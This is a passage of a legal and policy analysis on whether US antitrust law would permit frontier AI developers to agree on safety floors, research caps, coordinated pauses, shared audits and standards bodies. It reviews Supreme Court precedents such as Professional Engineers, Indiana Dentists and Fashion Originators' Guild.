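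*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* ended without a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and in October 1969 the court approved a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing. Fowler (1971), in *Sherman Act*, a law review note on the private suits that followed, argued that the per se rule should apply. He reasoned that price fixing is illegal per se even though buyers can still get the product, and that an agreement to keep a product off the market, or to stop the research behind it, is worse. He expected the carmakers to reply that technical and economic obstacles had caused the delay, an argument that might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

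No court decided that question in the private suits either. In 1973, the trial judge assumed that the companies had agreed to delay pollution controls, but dismissed demands by states and cities that they fit the controls to cars already on the road. He thought that sharing patents was lawful in itself and that the claim about dirty air belonged under nuisance law. The appeals court affirmed in 1976 because the harm the plaintiffs wanted repaired was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the digest in *Environmental Law Reporter* (1976). These rulings limit what victims of pollution can obtain under antitrust law, but they do not make an agreement to delay lawful.

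The carmakers had allegedly agreed to do less about a danger than competition would have made them do, which is nearly the opposite of a safety floor. A safety floor would resemble that agreement only if it also limited the developers' safety efforts, for example by barring them from exceeding 20% or from publicising their safety work individually.

A coordinated pause comes closer to what the settlement prohibited. The settlement's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred the companies from agreeing to delay installation or to "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but it allowed lawful joint research. The 1969 version had also barred them from sharing confidential information on the technology, according to *Environmental Law Reporter*'s digest of a 1981 order in the case. The settlement never bound other industries, but it suggests that the government objected less to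 shared research than to a shared timetable. The European Commission made a similar distinction when it fined German carmakers over emissions technology in 2021.

### What rivals may tell each other

Sharing information can violate Section 1 even if nobody agrees to act on it. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request the last price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. Together they accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States. None had agreed to follow any price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because a few large firms sold nearly identical boxes and the exchanges kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise might have.

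Nine years later, in the *Gypsum* case, the Court held that such exchanges are not illegal per se. Wallboard makers had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering. The Court said that exchanging information can sometimes make a market more competitive, and that the outcome depends on how the industry is structured and what the firms tell each other.

Officials still take these exchanges seriously. In March 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in a suit that accuses turkey producers of exchanging confidential price data through a service called Agri Stats and then cutting supply. The department took no position on whether the producers had done so, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). State attorneys general have argued that an exchange can be a violation by itself and that courts should judge each one under the rule of reason, according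 to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, a law firm's client alert. Companies also have less official reassurance than before. The Biden administration withdrew policy statements that protected some exchanges in healthcare and that firms in other industries had treated as a general guide, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

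A plaintiff would struggle to show harm from a warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards, because it gives a rival no information about prices or plans. Singh, writing for ProMarket in 2026, is more concerned about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to a powerful unreleased model so that they could find and fix security flaws. Singh warns that sharing technical data and best practices in a private circle could align the members' market behaviour. That could happen, but Singh gives no example of it, and the companies need not discuss commercial plans to fix each other's software.

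The safety floor creates a more sensitive exchange of information, because the auditor sees how each developer uses its compute. If the auditor circulates those figures, developers may be able to work out when a competitor will release its next model. They would learn little if the auditor reported only whether each firm passed. The developers don't need each other's figures, and withholding them would make the floor easier to defend.

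### Placing each form of agreement

US courts have yet to classify any of these arrangements among AI developers. The following is the most likely treatment on existing precedent.

| Agreement | Likely scrutiny | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason | Adding prices, release dates or compute plans |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason | Letting product teams see a rival's unreleased model |
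| Common test standard | Rule of reason | Requiring members to delay products together |
| Minimum safety share | Rule of reason, with some risk of a quick look | Agreeing to take the compute from capabilities research |
| Cap on capabilities research | Quick look, or the per se rule if the cap is naked | Setting a fixed cap that firms cannot escape by growing |
| Coordinated pause | Per se rule or quick look, with a contested case for the rule of reason | Stopping all development for a set time, regardless of test results |

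A federal statute, *15 USC 4302*, could change some of these entries because it requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to the standard-setting work of certain organisations. It would not cover every agreement that developers called a research venture or a standard.

### The running example under the rule of reason

Suppose subscribers challenge the 20% floor and the court applies the full rule of reason. The subscribers would probably define the market narrowly, as the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developers would want to include cheaper models that customers can download and run themselves. A plaintiff challenging an agreement between rivals does not always have to define the market precisely, especially if there is direct evidence of harm. The subscribers could also claim harm to competition in research itself, since the statute on joint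 ventures explicitly includes research and development markets among those a court should consider.

Market power would be easier to prove. Under their 2000 guidelines on collaboration, since withdrawn, the agencies generally did not challenge collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of any affected market. The reasoning, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, is that firms with a small combined share usually cannot raise prices or restrict output for long, because their customers can go elsewhere. Two small developers that agreed on a minimum safety standard could rely on that argument, but five leading developers could do so only if the court accepted a very broad definition of the market.

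The subscribers would then have to prove an effect. For the company in the earlier sample disclosure, which uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, the effect depends on where it finds the extra compute for safety:

- **Cut capabilities research.** If progress were proportional to the compute spent on it, the 15% cut would stretch a year's improvements to about 14 months. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, they would take about 13. Subscribers would have to prove a delay of a month or two a year in a field where nobody can observe the normal speed.
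- **Take compute from customers.** This would remove nearly two-thirds of the compute that serves them. Subscribers would notice the usage limits or higher prices immediately, and for that reason few companies would choose this.
- **Buy more chips.** The company could keep all its capabilities research by expanding its research compute by about 18%. The floor would then raise its costs without slowing it down. Some of the cost might reach customers, but the subscribers would have to prove that it did.

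The plaintiffs' best evidence would therefore be internal documents showing that the developers expected the floor to slow everyone down. Without such documents, or a visible change in price or service, the plaintiffs could easily lose at the first step. The developers have a realistic chance of winning there, but they could not rely on it, because the evidence against them would come from their own planning meetings.

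If the subscribers proved harm, the developers would need to show a benefit to competition. Whether safety counts as such a benefit is a separate legal question. The developers could also argue that the floor supports shared research, if they actually share it.

The subscribers would answer that a common safety test is a less restrictive alternative. The floor is vulnerable to this argument because it regulates how much compute developers devote to safety rather than how safe their models are. A developer that found a way to make its models equally safe with 8% of its research compute would still have to use 20% under the floor, but could use only 8% under a common test. The developers could reasonably reply, as of 2026, that nobody knows how to test for every danger, so a minimum of research is the best available substitute.

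Publishing each developer's share would restrict firms even less, since each could still choose its own. But it might not work. In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm gained 1 by defecting, so publicity would restore cooperation only if it made the defector lose more than 1. Under *Alston*, a court should not prefer an alternative that achieves much less, which would help the developers here.

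### When a floor becomes a cap

A developer that must use at least 20% of its research compute for safety can use at most 80% for everything else. Because a floor on safety work is also a cap on other work, relabelling the cap as a floor would not help.

It does matter how easily a firm can offset the limit by buying more compute. Under the 20% floor, the company needs 80 units of research compute, up from 68, to keep 64 units of capabilities research. If the developers instead agreed to spend no more than 15% of their total compute on capabilities research, the company would need about 427 units in total to keep its 64, more than four times what it has. If they agreed on a fixed limit of 54 units each, it could not keep its 64 however many chips it bought. The fixed limit therefore stops firms from competing on capabilities, while the floor lets them continue at a somewhat higher cost.

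A safety share and a cap on capabilities research also differ in purpose. Developers can describe a safety share as a way to get more safety research, whether or not capabilities research suffers. A cap has no effect unless it holds capabilities research below what some firm would have chosen. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, thinks collaboration in AI can help competition, but when it advised the agencies in 2026 it listed "the suppression of innovation" among the harms that antitrust law should look for. A court would need little economic analysis to find that harm in a fixed cap, so a quick look is likely and the per se rule is possible. Developers might avoid the per se rule if the cap were a necessary part of a larger joint project, but it is hard to think of a project that requires every member to do less research of its own.

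### The case against a coordinated pause

Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, June 2026) makes the fullest argument that US law is an obstacle to a pause. It responds to an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead agrees that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it would mostly change which company was ahead. He points to the 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop certain training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would.

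A useful pause therefore needs an agreement, which would look like a plain output restriction. Felstead relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive.

The risk depends on the design, and Felstead compares four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which dangerous test results trigger a pause:

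- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers sign a contract with each other to follow the scheme. This carries the greatest risk of per se treatment.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and tells everyone when to pause. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work.
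- **A legal requirement.** The developers pause because the law tells them to, so complying does not violate antitrust law.

Verification can help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Felstead argues that the firm commitments, notices and consequences for cheating that a pause needs could do the same, and would also reveal the agreement's terms. He says a court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason.

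### The case for the rule of reason

Defenders of an agreement can cite *Board of Regents* to argue against per se treatment. The NCAA had limited how many college football games could appear on television, which was an output restriction between competitors. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams cannot play a sport without agreeing on some things. In his longer paper, Felstead suggests that independent auditors and objective tests might support a similar argument for a pause. The comparison is strained, since AI companies already sell their products without an agreement to pause. The Court also found the NCAA's television plan unlawful under the rule of reason.

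A better argument for developers is that courts have no experience with agreements to pause development after a dangerous test result. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the Supreme Court said that courts classify a practice as a per se violation "only after considerable experience" with it. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about their industry to condemn the agreement per se, and the Court answered that the per se rule need not be justified again for every industry. Developers would therefore have to show that their kind of agreement is unfamiliar, not just that AI is new.

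An ordinary output cartel sells less in order to charge more, but a pause in training might let developers sell more of their current products, because chips that had been training new models could serve customers instead. Current products could become cheaper or more plentiful while new ones arrived later. A court would have to weigh these effects against each other, and the Supreme Court warned in *California Dental* against a quick look when the net effect on customers is unclear. This seems the strongest reason to examine a pause in full, although it depends on developers using the chips to serve customers rather than leaving them idle or buying fewer.

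It could also help if each developer promised to stop work only on its own model if that model failed an independent test, and to resume once it had fixed the problem. Such an agreement would look much more like a product safety standard, since no firm's failure would hold back a competitor. It would also protect the public less, because a rival with a similar model that had not yet failed could continue.

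The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors in November whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption is necessary, because existing principles can identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. That is plausible for a pause that follows a failed test, covers only the affected models and ends when the developer fixes the problem. It is much less plausible for a six-month halt to large training runs, which would restrict safe and dangerous projects alike.

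The plaintiffs in *Buist* allege something closer to the second kind, an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Huamani reports that they call it a "shortcut" around each company's responsibility for its own safety. If they can prove that the companies agreed only to this, the per se rule is a serious possibility. A court would more probably decline to apply that rule to a pause tied to test results, but would ask the developers to justify the pause early on, without requiring much proof of harm.

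## Whether safety can justify a restraint under US law

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a group of engineers in 1978, and it has rejected similar defences since. AI developers' obvious defence of a safety floor would be of the same kind, that it makes a dangerous technology safer.

### The engineers who would not quote a price

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who worked on projects such as bridges, factories and airports. From 1964, its code of ethics barred members from giving clients any price information that would let the clients compare engineers before choosing one. Clients had to choose an engineer based on background and reputation before negotiating a fee. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

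The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the rule but argued that it protected the public. It said that designing a sound and economical structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, and that an engineer who won the job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on this work. The argument had some force, because engineering fees came to about 5% of construction costs, while engineers' decisions directly determined 50% to 80% of the cost of a typical facility. A client who saved a little on the fee could end up with a wasteful or dangerous building.

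The trial court made no finding on whether bidding led to unsafe buildings, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court held that it did not need one. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public. The Court also saw that by raising this defence the Society admitted the harm to competition, since the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have left them. The Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

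The Supreme Court refused to exempt dangerous products from the Sherman Act. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if badly made, so such an exemption would leave little of the statute. An industry that believes competition does not suit it should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done.

Under the ruling, a client may still pay more for an engineer it trusts, and an individual engineer may still refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society wanted. The Court found that irrelevant, because one buyer's decision to ignore price does not allow the sellers to make the same decision for every other buyer.

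Five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful because it was much broader than necessary to prevent careless bids. But he doubted that a profession's rules should survive only if they promote competition. For example, a medical association that sets a minimum standard of competence may reduce the number of doctors, and he did not want to condemn such a standard in advance.

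The usual case for a safety floor closely resembles the engineers' defence, as O'Keefe (2021) acknowledges in a footnote to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*. Developers say that competition pushes each of them to spend too little on safety, which puts the public at risk. This is the best economic explanation of why they would want a floor, but it is a poor argument in court, because a developer that defends the floor as a way to stop a race also admits that it reduces competition.

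### Dentists, defence lawyers and colleges

The Indiana dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers said they were protecting their patients, because an insurer that looked only at an X-ray might refuse to pay for treatment that a full examination would have supported. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said the engineers had made the same argument, which assumed that customers who got the information they wanted would make dangerous choices. The Court added that the dentists had no evidence of harm to any patient, and that licensed dentists working for the insurers reviewed a claim before the insurers refused it.

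In its brief, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the government had said that the lack of evidence made it unnecessary to decide how the law should treat claims about quality of care. The Court relied on both the lack of evidence and a legal ground. A later defendant can therefore argue that better evidence might have mattered, but the legal ground is sufficient by itself.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is harder for AI developers to distinguish, because the benefit went to poor defendants and the buyer was the city. About 100 lawyers handled most of the court-appointed criminal defence work in Washington, DC, where the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 about 90% of them stopped taking new cases, and within two weeks the city had raised the rate to $35. The Court was willing to assume that the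 old rates were unreasonably low, that the defendants got better representation afterwards and that only a boycott would have produced the increase. It still condemned the boycott as price fixing, because courts do not judge whether price fixing is socially useful.

Developers could reply that the lawyers were raising their own pay, whereas a safety floor costs them money. That difference would help them avoid the per se rule, but it would not obviously help them justify the floor, because the Court refused to weigh the benefit to the lawyers' clients.

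In *Alston*, the NCAA asked for special treatment, arguing that its limits on athletes' benefits served higher education, which is not a commercial goal. The Supreme Court refused, as it had refused others who claimed to serve important social objectives. The law firm Constantine Cannon, in *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's "Procompetitive Rationale" in Unanimous Ruling*, concluded that a benefit is irrelevant if it does not enhance competition. On that view, the sincerity of the four companies' safety concerns, which the plaintiffs in *Buist* accept, is not a defence.

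### Overriding buyers and helping them

The Court was more lenient with the California Dental Association, whose rules restricted advertisements that promised discounts or high quality. The association had roughly 19,000 members, about three-quarters of the state's practising dentists, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), the Court voted five to four not to condemn the rules on a quick look, because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work and misleading claims could make it harder. The case went back for a full analysis, and in 2000 the Ninth Circuit found that the FTC had failed to prove its case.

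Both the engineers and the California dentists said they were protecting customers from bad choices. The engineers withheld prices so that clients could not choose on price, while the dentists claimed to be making information more reliable so that patients could choose better.

A useful test for an agreement among AI developers is what buyers would choose if they knew exactly how safe each model was. If they would still choose the faster and riskier model, an agreed minimum safety standard overrides their choice, and the Supreme Court has rejected safety as a justification for doing that since 1978. If they would choose the safer model but currently can't tell which it is, an agreement that helps them identify it improves competition.

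Suppose buyers would pay $30 a month for a safe model and $20 for a risky one, but cannot tell them apart, and that safety adds $6 to the monthly cost of serving each subscriber. A developer that skips the safety work saves $6 and loses no customers. Every developer therefore skips it, and buyers who expect this pay only $20. A reliable label would let a developer charge $10 more for a safe model that costs $6 more to serve, so developers would compete to be safe.

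The auditor in the running example could supply such a label, and the label alone would produce the benefit without a compulsory 20% minimum. The minimum would also remove the $20 model, which some buyers may prefer. The percentage is a poor label anyway, because a developer can waste compute on bad safety research. Developers defending the minimum would need evidence that buyers had looked for safety information and could not get it, and that firms with a higher audited share had fewer serious failures. They would also have to explain why publishing each firm's share was not enough. They could argue that customers understand a pass mark better than a percentage, but they would need evidence for that too.

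### Trust and safer products

Developers could also argue that a safety floor increases demand. An accident at one company may frighten customers away from all of them, but each company counts only its own lost sales when it sets its safety budget. If a floor prevents accidents and makes customers more willing to buy, the industry sells more, whereas a cartel reduces sales.

The NCAA had some success with this kind of argument in *Alston*, where the trial judge let it keep its limits on payments unrelated to education because professional-level salaries might have put off fans of college sport. But the judge found little evidence that the NCAA's restrictions had increased demand. AI developers would need better proof, such as records of hospitals or banks that had postponed buying AI because of safety fears, then bought it when they learned of the floor. Large institutions might plausibly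 do this, but someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and has never heard of the auditor is much less likely to. Higher sales alone would not be enough, since an agreement to conceal accidents could also increase sales by keeping customers calm.

The most promising argument is that cooperation produces something the developers could not produce alone. In the Indiana dentists' case, the Supreme Court gave efficiency in providing goods and services as an example of a benefit that can justify an agreement. The joint testing program in the running example would offer that kind of benefit. Five developers that pool what they know about attacks will probably find weaknesses that each would have missed, and a model tested this way might be good enough for work that no customer would now trust to AI. The developers could prove this with test results and the products they later released.

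That evidence would justify the testing program, but it would cover the 20% minimum only if the minimum were ancillary to the program.

### People who never bought the product

Many of the harms that worry AI developers would fall on people who are not their customers. Someone might use a model to design a pathogen, or an AI-run cyberattack might shut down a hospital that has never bought an AI system. Even well-informed customers have little reason to pay more to prevent these harms.

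Suppose a safety floor costs subscribers $100 million a year in delayed improvements but prevents expected harm worth $60 million to them and $900 million to everyone else. Society gains $860 million, but a court that counts only the effects on subscribers finds a net loss of $40 million and condemns the floor. O'Keefe accepts that only those effects count here, because the benefits of an agreement must reach consumers.

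No established US doctrine clearly avoids this result, though some come close:

- In a footnote to *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld marketing restrictions meant to protect the public from harm. But it limited this to restrictions with no anticompetitive effect, so the footnote helps only a floor that hardly needs an excuse.
- In *Alston*, the NCAA defended a restriction on athletes by its benefits to sports fans, who are in a different market. The athletes did not object to this, and the Supreme Court expressly left open whether it is allowed. Even if it is, the benefit must be to competition in the other market. The victim of a pathogen is not a customer in any market.
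- In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider whether an agreement among universities on financial aid had widened access for poorer students. This is one of the most generous decisions on social benefits, but the students were the universities' own customers.

Liability law offers an indirect way to justify a safety agreement. If developers had to pay for the harm their models did to strangers, preventing that harm would lower their costs, and customers could share the saving. However, each developer would then have its own reason to be careful and would need an agreement less. The case for an agreement is strongest for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, but then the company would not bear the full cost, so customers would save less.

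Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. He cites no case that took this approach. There is still a respectable argument for distinguishing *Professional Engineers*. The Court assumed that free choice improves every part of a bargain, including safety, but that reasoning does not cover bystanders, who are not part of the bargain. The Court also feared that an exception for dangerous goods would cover almost everything, whereas an exception limited to catastrophes would not.

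A trial judge would probably still reject this argument. The Supreme Court knew when it ruled that a bridge collapse can harm people who never hired an engineer. It also said that the statute bars courts from asking whether competition is good or bad, even where competition does not have its usual good effects. Only the Court or Congress could definitively change that rule.

### Could AI engineers regulate themselves as a profession?

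O'Keefe considers whether the case law on professions could keep a restraint from falling under the per se rule. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers but said in a footnote that a profession's public service might sometimes require different treatment. He derives three conditions for review under the rule of reason from that footnote and the later cases. A professional body must issue the restraint, the restraint must not directly affect price or the level of output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work.

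O'Keefe suggests that a code of ethics forbidding AI engineers to build unsafe AI could meet all three. Engineers already have rules of this sort. The Society that lost in 1978 tells its members to put public safety first, and its ethics board has said that an engineer may not remove emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money, or write software that understates a power plant's pollution. O'Keefe knows of no antitrust challenge to engineering ethics rules other than the 1978 case. He thinks there is a plausible argument for applying the rule of reason to the code, but does not predict that the code would survive it.

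The condition about a professional body is the hardest for AI developers to meet. When the Court decided *Professional Engineers*, states typically required a registered engineer to have a degree and four years of experience and to pass a written exam. An AI company can hire anyone to build its models, and no professional body can stop that person from doing the work. The agreement in the running example is also among five companies, and if they wrote a code for their own employees to adopt, a court would readily treat it as the companies' agreement. A licence may not be essential, because the reasoning in *California Dental* depended more on patients' difficulty in judging dental services than on the dentists' status. If so, AI developers would do better to prove that their customers have the same difficulty than to call themselves a profession.

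O'Keefe says that a refusal to build a defective product does not directly affect output. This claim is reasonable for a rule against releasing a model that fails a specified test. It is doubtful for a rule against "unsafe AI", a term he leaves undefined because experts disagree about its meaning, and wrong for a coordinated pause, which directly stops production. The 20% minimum falls somewhere between these cases.

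As for the market failure, developers know more about their models than most customers do. But when the customer is a bank with its own security team, the gap is smaller than the one between dentist and patient. For some of the most serious dangers, even the developers do not know how safe their models are.

O'Keefe's strongest precedent is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The association had told doctors not to work with chiropractors, saying that it wanted to protect patients from unscientific treatment. A federal appeals court held that this motive was enough to avoid the per se rule. The association still lost, and the same court affirmed that result in 1990, partly because the association had not shown that it needed a boycott instead of educating the public. A court might therefore examine AI developers' professional code more fully instead of applying the per se rule,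 but the developers could still lose if a less restrictive alternative was available.

### Why courts leave the choice to Congress

The main argument for condemning an agreement even when a court accepts that it saves lives is that a judge in an antitrust case is badly placed to weigh safety against competition. In 1898 Judge Taft, who later became chief justice, refused to set out on the "sea of doubt" that would follow if courts had to decide how much competition was good for the public. The doubt would be considerable with AI. In Gan's model, extra safety compute reduces risk more than twice as much under one starting assumption as under another. A judge who accepted safety as a defence would have to choose between such figures, mostly on evidence from the defendants, and then decide how many months of slower progress the reduction in risk was worth.

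Defendants also have reasons to exaggerate. A founder of the Indiana dentists' federation told colleagues that "The name of the game is money", though the federation's lawyers later spoke of patient care. Congress can attach conditions to an exemption, appoint an agency to supervise it and repeal it if companies abuse it, while a court that upholds an agreement can do much less of this.

The weakness of the reply is that Congress may do nothing. The Court's rule applies equally whether Congress has rejected a proposal or never discussed it, so a floor that would save many lives could remain unlawful simply because Congress had not passed a bill. That is a good reason to press Congress for an exemption, but a weaker reason to let five competitors decide for themselves how much competition the public can safely have.

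## How audits, penalties and exclusion change the legal risk

Audits, fines and exclusion give developers a reason to keep a promise they would otherwise gain by breaking. But these measures help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement and were not free to ignore it. Exclusion can also harm a developer that never joined the agreement.

### Publishing a judgment and enforcing it

Radial keratotomy is an operation that corrects short sight with shallow cuts in the cornea. In 1980 the American Academy of Ophthalmology, which had more than 9,400 members, issued a press release that called the operation "experimental" and urged caution until researchers knew more. Eight ophthalmologists sued under Section 1, alleging that the Academy's members had conspired against them. A jury found for the Academy after a month-long trial, and the federal appeals court in Chicago said the case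 should never have gone to trial.

Judge Easterbrook wrote in *Ronald A. Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989) that "there can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The Academy had not told its members to stop performing the operation, disciplined those who continued, or induced hospitals and insurers to refuse it. One plaintiff performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 in 1983. The plaintiffs may have lost some patients because of the press release, but only through persuasion, and Easterbrook thought the remedy for a mistaken opinion was more speech. He said that cases involving other associations had included "enforcement devices", such as boycotts of members who did not conform.

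Five AI developers could rely on this decision if they published a joint opinion that a careful company devotes at least 20% of its research compute to safety, but not if they promised each other to do so, even without a penalty. Easterbrook counted an agreement not to make or buy certain products as an enforcement device, and the macaroni makers lost over a resolution that set no penalty. He also pointed out that ophthalmology had thousands of providers, so if one turned patients away, another would step in. Customers of the leading AI developers have far fewer alternatives.

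A published standard can also help competition. A maker of pipe couplings complained that a trade association had written a specification for its members' cheaper coupling and persuaded plumbing authorities to refer to it. In *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Judge Breyer found nothing wrong with this. The specification gave buyers an inexpensive way to check what they were getting, saved the manufacturers from duplicating each other's work, and might help to assure quality. Antitrust law does not protect a competitor from losing sales for those reasons. The outcome could be different if a company coerced a standards body into adopting its specification, or prevented competitors from seeking approval.

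Elsewhere in the opinion, Breyer explained why courts distrust some kinds of monitoring. In an industry with few firms, all of them may prefer high prices, but each would like to win customers with a secret discount. A pricing system that makes discounts easier to detect helps keep prices high. An audit supports a safety floor in the same way, because the auditor can catch a developer that quietly moves compute back to capabilities research. The audit makes a lawful floor more useful, but it worsens the harm to competition if the floor is unlawful.

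### Private fines and tribunals

In the 1930s, 176 manufacturers of women's clothes belonged to the Fashion Originators' Guild, which fought rivals who copied its members' designs and sold the copies for less. The designs had no patent or copyright protection, so the Guild registered them itself, sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and ran trial and appeal tribunals. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. The Guild also audited its members' books and fined those who supplied retailers that didn't cooperate. One fine was $1,500, and the Guild warned that the next would be $5,000.

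The Supreme Court condemned the scheme in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for interstate commerce and punished violations in its own tribunals, and objected that members had to reveal "the intimate details of their individual affairs". It also upheld the FTC's refusal to hear much of the Guild's evidence that the scheme protected workers and consumers. The Court said the manufacturers could not have combined to suppress copying even if every state had made it unlawful. By that reasoning, AI developers could not jointly punish a competitor for dangerous practices, even if those practices broke the law.

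The Guild set out to destroy a cheaper kind of product, which is a much worse purpose than that of a safety floor. It also had the power to do so, because its members sold more than 60% of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more. A floor that binds only the firms that join it has something like the Guild's audits and fines but not its boycott. The Court judged the scheme as a whole, so it did not decide whether the audits and fines alone would have been unlawful.

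### Safety codes in the hands of competitors

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel before a boiler runs dry, because a dry boiler might explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel then introduced a version with a time delay and, in 1971, took an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

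A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the Society whether a device with a time delay complied, and worded it to get a negative answer. The chairman then wrote the answer. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

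In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the Society liable for what its volunteers did in its name, even if they acted only for their own benefit. The Society had let the chairman interpret the code without "meaningful safeguards". The Court did not decide how it would treat a good-faith interpretation reasonably based on safety. The safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face the same risk. For example, an employee of one member might rule that a competitor's unusual safety research did not count towards the minimum.

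Competitors can also capture a standard by recruiting voters. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. They directed these voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

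A jury found that the largest steel producer had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes. But because the producer had subverted the association's process, the jury still awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which was trebled by law.

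When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Court decided only that the producer did not have the immunity that protects lobbying. But it also indicated that a private safety standard is easier to defend if it rests on the objective judgment of experts and members with a financial interest cannot bias the process. Most lower courts therefore apply the rule of reason to standards, and a federal statute now requires it for qualifying standards bodies. AI developers may find it awkward to rely on objective experts, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for them. These employees could advise a standards body without having a vote.

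The danger to competitors is greatest when suppliers enforce the standard. The American Gas Association twice refused its seal of approval to a ceramic burner that its manufacturer, Radiant Burners, said was safer and more efficient than approved models. In an amended complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that some of its competitors were represented on the committee that decided. Gas utilities in the association also refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. In its original complaint, Radiant Burners (1957) called those utilities legal monopolies in the communities they served, so a household that bought the burner would have had no other source of gas.

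The lower courts dismissed the suit, and the appeals court reasoned that the manufacturer had not alleged harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court reversed in *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), because the Sherman Act forbids a joint refusal of this kind and nobody would buy a burner they could not use. The manufacturer still had to prove its allegations.

### When a group may expel a member

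About 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest ran a purchasing cooperative. In 1978 they expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without giving it notice, a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the ordinary price, but it lost its share of the profits. In its last year as a member, Pacific had received about $10,000 in profits, on sales of about $7.6 million.

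In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. It said that courts should use the rule of reason unless the group has market power or exclusive access to something that firms need to compete. The boycotts that the Court had previously condemned per se had often cut a competitor off from a necessary supply, facility or market. The firms behind them had often been dominant and had generally lacked a plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient. O'Keefe describes boycotts, including refusals to produce certain products, as usually illegal per se, but *Northwest* allows more use of the rule of reason than that description suggests.

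The Court also accepted that a cooperative must be able to make and enforce reasonable rules. It gave less weight to hearings. A fair hearing does not save an expulsion that is unlawful per se, and an otherwise lawful expulsion does not require one. A hearing may still be worth holding, because it can produce a written reason, which is better evidence than one that lawyers supply afterwards.

The law firm Severson reports a later case in which journalists challenged the membership rules of a Hollywood press association. Members got better access to film stars, but the film companies controlled that access and the association lacked market power. The rules therefore had not cut the journalists off from anything they needed. AI developers could make a similar argument if an expelled firm could still hire independent testers and get the same results.

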